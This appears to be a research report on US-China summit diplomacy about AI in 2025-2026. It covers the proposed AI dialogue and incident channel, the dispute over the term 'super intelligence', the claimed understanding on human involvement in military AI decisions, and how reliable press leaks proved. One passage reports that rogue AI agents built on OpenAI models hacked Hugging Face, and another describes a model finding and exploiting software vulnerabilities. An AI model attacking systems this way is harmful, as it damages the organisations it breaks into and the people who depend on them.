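Later descriptions overstate what the sentence says. Fudan University's researchers write that "both sides expressed their commitment" to further cooperation on AI, but the readout attributes the idea to Xi alone. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump meeting with Xi but China suggests trade deal isn't done* (2025), repeats Xi's list but credits the remarks to a published report of what he said, so it is not independent evidence of what happened at the meeting.

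It is unclear whether the US government's account of Busan mentioned AI. The fullest American description comes from outside government. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS wrote in May 2026 that China had raised AI as a general area for cooperation, that the leaders had not discussed it in depth, and that no follow-on discussions had taken place. Remler led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks. But the Biden administration had left office nine months before Busan, and in the article he and Stokes do not say how they learned what was discussed there.

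## Official statements on the summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Their trade negotiators also discussed it in New York in September. The two governments came closest to a common text that month, when each published a list of results containing nearly the same three sentences on AI. In May and November, the most specific American claims came from television interviews, and China's published statements were more general.

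### Beijing, May 2026

Trump left Beijing on 15 May, and China announced the result on AI four days later. Answering a question at a daily briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He also said the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. In Xinhua's report he gives no date, participants or agenda for the dialogue, and does not mention risk or safety. The Chinese readout of the Woodside summit in 2023 was vague in the same way.

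The United States issued no matching text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, announces a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and Xi's autumn visit to Washington. Much of the rest concerns trade, including an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least 17 billion dollars a year in Chinese purchases of American farm products. After Guo's briefing, Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

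Trump confirmed that the United States and China had discussed guardrails for AI, but it was unclear whether he favoured them. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump answered, "That could be. We talked about it." He then said that guardrails were difficult to agree on while the countries were competing, but a moment later said that "we want to have some guardrails".

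Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, he called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable. The first exchange on record took place in New York about eighteen weeks after the summit.

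Both governments confirmed that the presidents had discussed AI and wanted officials to continue. The purpose of the talks is less certain. Only Bessent gave one, which was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. That is a fairly narrow task, and it would not require either government to accept limits on its own AI. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader purpose before the summit. According to the newsletter, he wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which could apply to almost any safety problem. Guo's announcement was compatible with both purposes.

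### New York, September 2026

China's account of the talks on 20 September appeared in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Despite its headline, the article is about trade until its last sentence, which reports that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". It names Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. It does not name any AI specialists, though some may have attended.

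The article calls the consultations on economic and trade issues "candid, in-depth and constructive". It does not describe the tone of the discussion on AI or mention any proposal.

The proposed notification mechanism, which Bessent described to reporters, is known only from the American side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, an Axios report (Berkowitz, 2026), confirms that Bessent focused on the incident channel during that weekend's meetings. China's one sentence neither supports nor contradicts this.

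The talks between Bessent and He in New York were probably the first session of the new dialogue. The lists that the two governments published after the Washington summit both refer to the "next exchange", so the governments must have counted an earlier one. Neither list identifies it, however, and the governments could also have meant the presidents' own conversation that week.

### Washington, September 2026

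The White House released its fact sheet on Xi's visit late on Friday 25 September, and China published its list the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, using The Korea Times's quotations from the fact sheet and Xinhua's English version of the Chinese list.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
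| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The points come in the same order and mostly in the same words, so the negotiators very likely agreed on one passage, which each government then adapted. They evidently negotiated the wording of another phrase too. In May the American fact sheet based the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" on "fairness and reciprocity", but by September both governments were using "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The negotiators very likely took at least as much care over the wording on AI.

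The points common to both texts show that both governments wanted a dialogue covering benefits as well as risks, another exchange within about two months, and a channel for incidents. The White House had described the 2024 Geneva talks mainly in terms of risk, while China had also stressed opportunities. The 2026 wording is closer to China's approach, but China may not have had to push for it, since Trump also liked to talk about the benefits of AI.

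The American text's "by November" allows the next exchange to take place earlier than the Chinese text's "in November", for example in October. Almost any reader of either text would have accepted a meeting in the first three weeks of November.

The more important uncertainty is whether the governments meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen or a separate session for officials, since the word "exchange" fits either. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the presidents' meeting. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that an "AI-specific dialogue" was due in November, which sounds more like a session for officials.

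Neither passage mentions non-state actors, whom Bessent had presented in May as the reason for talking. Neither mentions military AI, nuclear weapons, export controls or human control of AI, although Xi spoke about human control at the White House that week.

### What the incident channel is for

Each text has only one sentence on the incident channel, and describes it as a bilateral channel for communication about incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

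Later descriptions do not settle this. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story published by Mint, reports that the two countries are to notify each other of "threats" related to AI. Bessent spoke of "national security incidents" in September and "serious incidents" in November. These terms mean different things. If a criminal group stole a powerful model from an American company, that would be a threat to China before it had caused any incident there. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a foreign computer network by mistake, American officials might call it a serious incident, while Chinese officials might consider it an embarrassing problem for the company to fix.

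The texts also leave out who would answer the call. On the American side it could be the Treasury, which negotiated the channel, or the White House, or an agency with technical staff such as CAISI. The texts do not require either government to use the channel, to give a warning within a set time, or to reply to one. Officials may have settled some of this privately.

China's list adds separately, after its eight numbered items, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It does not specify how the memorandum relates to the AI channel. An accident with an AI-controlled drone near Taiwan would seem to fall under both, and an officer trying to prevent escalation would need to know which channel to use.

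### The dispute over "super intelligence"

The White House fact sheet reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new name "super intelligence", but China's list does not include this. Trump had been promoting the name because he thought the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. After the talks, he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it.

China neither explicitly confirmed nor denied what Trump wrote, as Mint noted. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson quoted by Mint said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and that all parties could discuss the question further and "seek consensus in light of the latest situation". Seeking consensus implies that the parties have not yet agreed, so the statement fits badly with the American claim.

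In Xinhua's English report on the Shenzhen summit, which People's Daily published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence". Chinese editors were willing to print the American term when reporting Trump's words, but did not attribute it to Xi.

The dispute has little effect on what the September texts cover. The administration uses "SI" to mean AI in general, so the American and Chinese sentences probably mean the same thing. If it used the term only for AI that surpasses humans, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover cyberattacks and malfunctions involving present systems, and the two governments would have agreed to different channels.

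The episode shows how much can depend on one leader's impression of the other. Trump may have mistaken Xi's politeness for agreement, or Xi may have said something kind about the name that the ministry did not want to adopt as policy. The published record does not show which happened.

### What the leaders said in Washington

Trump's own statements on AI were quite different from the texts his government approved. Before the summit, he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation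 and competition* (2026).

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI for good, and to keep its development "always under human control".

The texts do not really contradict either remark, although the remarks sound incompatible with each other. Trump could accept everything in the AI passage without accepting any limit on American companies, because neither exchanging views nor setting up a line for reporting accidents slows any company down. Xi's call for human control does not appear in the passage, even in China's version. Perhaps the Americans refused it, or perhaps China never proposed it for the list and Xi meant it as a general statement of principle.

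### Bessent's plan for the dialogue

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent gave the fullest official description of what the dialogue should cover, in an address to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the same Reuters story in The Straits Times.

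Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices on how to evaluate and test advanced models before their release, and on how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

This agenda was much wider than the one he had described in May. Stopping a terrorist group from obtaining a model depends partly on security at the company that made it. Testing before release measures what the model can do, whoever uses it, and a government that shares its testing methods may also reveal what it is worried about and what its tests miss. The new wording on human judgment was close to Xi's wording in September.

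The speech is good evidence of what the United States intended shortly before the summit, but weaker evidence of an agreed agenda, because Bessent said "we also expect" and China published no corresponding list of subjects.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi and Trump met on 19 November. In Xinhua's English report of that day, Xi says the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The report does not mention military AI, the new dialogue or the incident channel.

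Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Straits Times, summarized the Chinese readout as saying that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. Xinhua's English report supports this only loosely, since the two leaders recommend cooperation in separate paragraphs and seem to mean different things by it. Xi's sentence is about danger, while Trump lists AI with farm products and energy, as if it were mainly something to trade. The only agreement in the report is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship, and the report does not say whether the plan will include AI.

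There may be a fuller Chinese version, because Bloomberg also quotes Xi as saying that disagreements should be "managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", a line that is not in the English report. China published two texts after the Lima summit, and the points on AI missing from the readout were in the other text, so a sentence's absence from a single Chinese text is not strong evidence.

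The English report also does not mention chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Xi had complained openly about export controls at Woodside, but in the Shenzhen report he asks only that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on trade. Bloomberg interpreted his remark about disagreements as a veiled reference to the new US measures.

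At the APEC summit that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented Trump's and Xi's approaches as opposites.

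Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports this remark and Trump's announcement at a White House press conference on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which he did not explain. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a weaker version, in which the two countries "could work together" on safeguards.

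Trump can oppose global rules and favour some rules agreed with China without contradicting himself. That may be what he meant, since he regards the two countries as the only serious competitors. But he has not named any rule that he and Xi agreed on.

### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent did name one in a CNBC interview on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, another Reuters story, reports that he called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

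The White House published a fact sheet on the trip that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), but VOA reported the following week that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Frudd asked the White House for further comment and had received no reply when his article was published.

Without a text, the exact terms depend on Bessent's spoken words, and he put the point in three ways that do not match:

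- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes. This is very broad, and could include a computer's choice of which supply truck to send first.
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This would leave smaller actions to machines.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This covers the start of an operation, and a human could give the order and then let the weapons choose their own targets.

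Each version also uses words it does not define. A person who presses a button because a computer recommends it is "involved", even if they had no time to judge the recommendation. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons used the stronger word "control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

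The meaning of "major" is just as important. According to Frudd, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities. Bessent did not say whether a drone attack on, for example, one radar station would count as a major action, so it is unclear whether the understanding would restrict that command at all.

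There are still reasons to take his statement seriously. He was with Trump when the meeting with Xi opened, spoke the next day, and repeated the claim during the interview. He also made it in public, where Beijing could contradict him. The subject was a natural one for the two leaders, given the Lima statement, Xi's repeated calls for human control and Bessent's own speech ten days earlier.

On the other hand, a treasury secretary is an unusual person to announce a limit on warfare, and Bessent had an interest in showing that the trip had succeeded. The administration had also claimed in September that Xi agreed to the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply had been noticeably cooler. Similarly, Xi may have told Trump in Shenzhen only that AI must always remain under human control. An American in the room could reasonably have understood this to include weapons,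 even though Xi had promised nothing specific about them.

Most likely, the leaders discussed human control and nobody objected to the principle. Xi may have accepted a particular rule for military AI, but this is unproven. The claim that he did is much broader than what was agreed in Lima because it would extend beyond nuclear weapons, but the evidence is clearly weaker than for Lima, where both governments published the same words.

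Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for AI-based attacks.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration on nuclear weapons, which reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Neither Global Times nor the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *APEC Summit* (2026), mentions AI in its summary of the declaration. The declaration would have been a convenient place for a sentence on human control. Russia may have been the obstacle, since Sullivan has said that it opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, but no published account shows that anyone proposed such a sentence.

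### Whether the November exchange happened and the channel works

There appears to be no public record of a separate exchange on AI between experts or officials in November 2026. The exchange promised in the September texts may have been the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month, which Bessent had said on 10 November would advance the dialogue. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but there is no sign that they discussed anything as technical as the testing methods Bessent had described.

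Officials could also have met privately, in Shenzhen or elsewhere, but neither government has reported such a meeting. Both published accounts of the 2024 Geneva talks within days, even though they had little to report. Their silence this time makes a separate session less likely, though still possible.

The incident channel does not appear to be working yet either. Reuters reported on 10 November that Bessent said the two sides had "agreed to establish" it. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), covering the same speech, reported that they "are establishing" it. Both phrases describe an unfinished channel, and no later announcement seems to have named a contact point, reported a test or declared the channel open. Governments might keep a telephone number or a duty roster secret, but they would have little reason to hide that the channel worked after listing it among the results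 of a summit.

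## How AI reached the leaders' agendas

Neither government published a full agenda before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Researchers at Fudan University who wanted to know whether AI would come up had to work from press reports, many of which cited unnamed officials.

### How officials prepare a summit

American and Chinese officials usually hold hundreds of calls and meetings to prepare a summit, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Unpacking the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Sarah Beran, who oversaw the American preparations for Woodside, describes the process in the US-China Business Council's interview *Trump-Xi Summit*. In the past, the national security adviser negotiated with Wang Yi, and the National Security Council's senior director for China dealt with a Chinese assistant foreign minister or vice foreign minister. Logistics start to take over six weeks to two months before the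 meeting. A presidential state visit to China involves around 900 travellers, several planes and heavy equipment, and the US embassy and the Chinese Foreign Ministry negotiate every detail.

The agencies within each government have to agree among themselves before the two governments can bargain over deliverables. On narcotics, Beran says, the White House, the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration have to settle on specific requests, and then China's public security and foreign ministries have to coordinate a response. She says a general promise to do more has no effect in the Chinese system. An AI deliverable would need similar coordination by bodies such as CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration, which may be why the two governments have found it easier to announce talks on AI than rules for it.

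The bargaining before the Beijing summit was mostly about trade. The Star's *Trump-Xi summit shaped by uncertainty, not strategy* (2026), a South China Morning Post article from mid-April, reports that Beijing wanted about a dozen deliverables, ranging from Taiwan to "dialogue on global issues", but the Americans showed limited interest. Washington wanted China to buy Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef. The article does not mention AI, though a dialogue on global issues could have included it. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived, Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) still listed only rare earths, a board of trade and Chinese purchases as the concrete results Washington wanted. AI was on the agenda by then, so the presidents would discuss it, but that did not mean officials had a result ready.

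Leaders can disrupt these preparations at a late stage. Trump postponed the trip from the end of March to mid-May because of the war with Iran. In February, Magnier's *Trump-Xi summit preparations falter as planning gaps unsettle Beijing* (2026) reported that analysts and former officials blamed the thin preparations partly on Trump's reluctance to delegate. About three weeks before the original date, the White House still had no final list of the officials and executives who would travel, according to Semafor's *Trump’s China trip planning still scattershot, sources say* (2026). When the trip went ahead, Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined the delegation in Alaska, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

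On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the new AI dialogue would be called the "US-China AI dialogue", The Business Times reported. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is'*. By 25 September the White House was calling the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

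### The forecast before Woodside

Biden's team had to push to get AI onto the agenda in 2023. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. It later decided that it had little to lose by including AI.

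Four days before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang. It cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

There were reasons to doubt this at the time. Breaking Defense reported that Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, told a press briefing before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. It also found no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction. The United States had removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own nonbinding declaration on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department explained two days before the summit that the passage might have stopped other countries from signing.

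The Woodside readouts contain no such pledge. The nuclear part of the forecast came true a year later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, as Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reported. No text from both governments has included the part about autonomous weapons. The closest equivalent is the unwritten understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026.

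The sources may have known of a real proposal and described it as already agreed. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House was interested in engaging China on AI in nuclear command. If Sullivan's longer figure for the Lima negotiations is right, those negotiations had already begun. But readers in November 2023 could not tell whether China had accepted an American proposal, and the article did not say which government, if either, the two sources worked for.

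### Mythos and the Beijing summit

AI returned to the agenda in spring 2026, after the Trump administration had for more than a year shown little interest in discussing AI safety with China. The most common explanation is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, a Reuters story. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that the model may also be able to quickly turn such flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave early access to a small group of trusted users, none of them Chinese. Banks and governments elsewhere rushed to repair their systems, while China had to worry about flaws it could not use Mythos to find.

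On 24 April a US Treasury official told the press that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, including threats from non-state actors. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* summarises the report. The talks could cover AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Bessent was leading for the United States. China had not yet named a counterpart, but Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had taken part in discussions on setting up the talks. The presidents would decide whether to put AI on the formal agenda.

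Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* said the news agency could not immediately verify the Journal's report. Asked about the report the next day, China's Foreign Ministry said it had "no information available at this time", but the Chinese embassy in Washington said China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks.

On 10 May, days before the summit, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a "channel of communication" on AI but had not decided how formal it should be, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two American officials told Reuters that AI would be a leading topic of the talks but that substantive commitments were unlikely. A source briefed on China's outreach said that Beijing had proposed a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao.

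On the American side, there is fairly good evidence that Mythos caused this change. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Gewirtz and Sullivan, who served under Biden, date the administration's change of attitude to the same few weeks. The Treasury's announcement came in the same month as Anthropic's.

The evidence is more mixed on the Chinese side. In Busan, six months before Mythos, Xi had already listed AI as an area for cooperation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in the ChinaTalk interview that he had heard that some people in Beijing treated Mythos as just another cyber problem, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk. His impression, which he said did not come from inside information, was that the Americans were pushing the subject. That is compatible with the Reuters report,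 because the Americans could have raised the subject and the Chinese suggested who should discuss it.

Bessent gave a different reason for the talks, telling CNBC that he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Geopolitechs sees the American lead more as a worry for Washington than as a bargaining advantage. It argues that if Washington starts to review powerful models before release, American companies will slow down and Chinese ones will catch up, so Washington wants China to adopt similar checks. This would help explain why an administration so keen to win the AI race became willing to talk to its main competitor.

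In Beijing, the presidents gave AI less time than forecasts had suggested, and CSIS describes the discussion as light. Three sources had told Reuters that chip export controls could come up, along with an American bill to restrict China's access to semiconductor supply chains. But Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) quotes Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying "we did not talk about chip export controls" at the bilateral meeting. Trump then told reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Next Web. Both statements could be true, because Greer spoke before the second day of the summit, and the presidents could have discussed the sale of one chip without discussing export controls in general.

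### Why the Treasury leads

No published document explains why the White House gave AI talks to the Treasury. The simplest reason is that Bessent's team was already preparing the Beijing trip, as Hass and Chan point out in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*. Bessent and Greer also had a working channel to Beijing when AI became urgent that spring. They had met He Lifeng in Paris in March and spoke to him again by video on 30 April, according to The Star's *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026).

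Other agencies had less influence. A person familiar with the planning told the South China Morning Post in April that the State Department was "stuck on the sidelines" and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "didn't get an invitation to the party". Beran said before the summit that the old negotiating channels through the National Security Council were missing. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that Trump regularly consults senior economic officials on China policy, while China specialists are often left out of major decisions.

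Mythos also gave the Treasury its own reason to be involved. Bessent met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss their vulnerabilities and came away alarmed, according to the Los Angeles Times, and then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before their release. By mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix their software and planned to do the same with smaller ones. A Treasury secretary would normally deal with a threat to the banking system, but specialists disagree about whether the Treasury should also lead talks on AI risks outside finance.

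Liao was a natural choice to match Bessent, since China's Finance Ministry is the Treasury's counterpart. Choosing him would also have taken the lead away from the Foreign Ministry. Rush Doshi, who led the earlier talks for the United States, thought Beijing had limited what those talks could achieve by sending diplomats rather than a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. But a finance ministry is not a technical agency for AI either, which Reuters gave as one reason for low expectations.

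He Lifeng, who far outranks Liao, led the Chinese side in New York in September instead. Liao may still have a role at the working level, where much of the preparation takes place.

### Forecasts for the Washington summit

*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report published on 21 July, cited five people who said that the governments would hold talks on AI in September, probably before the presidents met on the 24th during Xi's visit to Washington. Four of the five said that Bessent would lead the American side. Three said that the agenda, location and other participants were still undecided. Only one described what China wanted, which was real engagement and technical discussions instead of political talks.

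Two days later Trump said he and Xi would talk about AI again in September, according to Asia Times (2026). This confirmed that the leaders planned to discuss AI, but not the separate talks that Reuters had reported. Bessent, Greer and He held a video call of more than an hour in late July to prepare for the visit, Axios reported in *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). In his statement to Axios, Bessent stressed rare earths, farm products and the new boards for trade and investment.

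By early September the leaks were more detailed. On the 4th, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cited two sources who expected an AI dialogue in the middle of the month. One of them said that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Americans intended to complain about distillation, or training a model on another model's output, which they accuse Chinese companies of using to copy American models.

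The subject had become more pressing since the spring. In late August OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers disclosed that nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face in July.

Chen also reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese contacts about American proposals. In preparatory meetings, Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks, which, according to three sources, they saw as a major deliverable for the summit. They had not decided who would lead the talks for China. He Lifeng was the likely choice, but one source said Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership who coordinates technology policy.

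The American government's response varied between versions of the Reuters story. In GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a White House official says "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". In another version by Chen, a Treasury spokesperson says no meeting is planned. In ThePrint's version, the Treasury says the two sides "may meet in October", and the White House declines to comment.

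Sixteen days after the Reuters story, Bessent and He discussed AI in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The governments therefore very likely counted the New York talks as the dialogue's first session, which their published lists left unclear. Reuters's sources had expected talks devoted to AI alone, but the meeting also covered tariff cuts, according to *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026).

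The White House statement was misleading, because anyone who relied on it would have expected no talks before the summit, or talks in October if they had also seen the Treasury's later comment. It may still have been literally true on 4 September if the two sides had not fixed a date, and 20 September is a little late to count as the middle of the month.

Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, was asked in early September whether the presidents might consider easing controls on technology. He replied "I don't think so", IANS (2026) reported, because Trump had already offered to sell China the H200 and China had not really taken up the offer. He was firmer on CNBC, saying "It will not be" when asked if the subject would be on the agenda, according to Financial News' *Lutnick* (2026). Greer said after the New York talks that export controls had not been on the AI agenda there.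 But Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests that week, so Xi may well have raised them with Trump anyway.

On the morning of the summit, Trump posted about leaving AI "exactly where it is", which seemed to rule out any change. He added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), according to Reuters' *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The next morning, the US ambassador to China, David Perdue, was still playing down concrete results. He told Fox News that perhaps the best thing the visit had achieved was "to continue the conversation", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Big Xi Meeting Produces Single Laughable Takeaway*. That evening, the White House announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

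### How the forecasts turned out

| Date | Forecast | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear control | Two unnamed sources, to Patrick and colleagues | No pledge at Woodside; a statement on nuclear weapons in Lima a year later |
| November 2023 | No "agreement" on AI | Matt Murray, on the record | Broadly right; the presidents agreed only to hold talks |
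| April 2026 | AI would be on the agenda in Beijing | A Treasury official | Right |
| May 2026 | Bessent would lead AI talks for the United States | Unnamed people, to the Wall Street Journal | Right |
| May 2026 | Liao Min would lead for China | One unnamed source, to Reuters, describing a Chinese proposal | He Lifeng led in New York |
| May 2026 | Substantive commitments on AI were unlikely | Two unnamed US officials, to Reuters | Right |
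| May 2026 | Chip export controls could come up | Three unnamed sources, to Reuters | Greer said they did not; Trump said he and Xi discussed the H200 |
| July 2026 | The governments would hold AI talks in September | Five unnamed sources, to Chen | Right |
| July 2026 | China wanted technical talks, not political ones | One unnamed source, to Chen | Unconfirmed; senior economic officials led the talks |
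| September 2026 | A dialogue only on AI in mid-September | Two unnamed sources, to Chen | Talks on 20 September, combined with trade |
| September 2026 | No AI meeting planned for mid-September | A White House official | Misleading |
| September 2026 | The presidents would not consider easing technology controls | Lutnick, on the record | No easing announced; unclear whether Xi asked for it |
| 24 September 2026 | AI would stay "exactly where it is" | Trump, on social media | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits on AI |

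Leaks in 2026 about whether a meeting would take place and who would lead the American side were reliable. Many people have to know about a meeting to arrange it, and officials usually settle these points early. Leaks about who would lead the Chinese side were less useful, probably because Beijing decided late. In July, one of Chen's sources expected Chinese officials to deliberate for another month before choosing their participants.

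Leaks about what the governments would agree to were much less reliable. The Woodside forecast is the clearest failure, but several subjects that Reuters's sources named in September 2026 are also missing from the published results. Neither government's list mentions distillation or companies policing themselves. The officials who predicted few commitments were more accurate, but their forecast was easier to make because most summits between rivals produce little.

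The number of sources behind a claim is a useful but imperfect guide to its reliability. In the July report, the number ranged from five for the talks themselves to one for what China wanted, and the later evidence is strongest for the claims with the most sources. But five people who attended the same briefing, or heard about it from the same colleague, would add little to one another's accounts. Named officials are also not always more reliable than unnamed ones. Bessent said publicly in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, which was about ten weeks too early. His remarks in New York about the dialogue and the notification mechanism were much more accurate, but he made them just after negotiating and only days before the announcement.

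The table may also make some accurate leaks look wrong, because governments do not publish everything they agree, and a private understanding on AI might never appear in a readout. Beran says some understandings become known only through press reports, leaks and later changes in behaviour. She thinks the United States privately agreed after Busan to hold off on new measures against China, although this appears in no official text.

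### Why officials leak agendas

Officials seldom explain why they talk to reporters anonymously, but one motive may be to manage expectations. Gewirtz noticed that both governments told the press before the Beijing summit that AI might come up. If officials also warn that commitments are unlikely, as the two Americans did, even an agreement to keep talking can look like a success.

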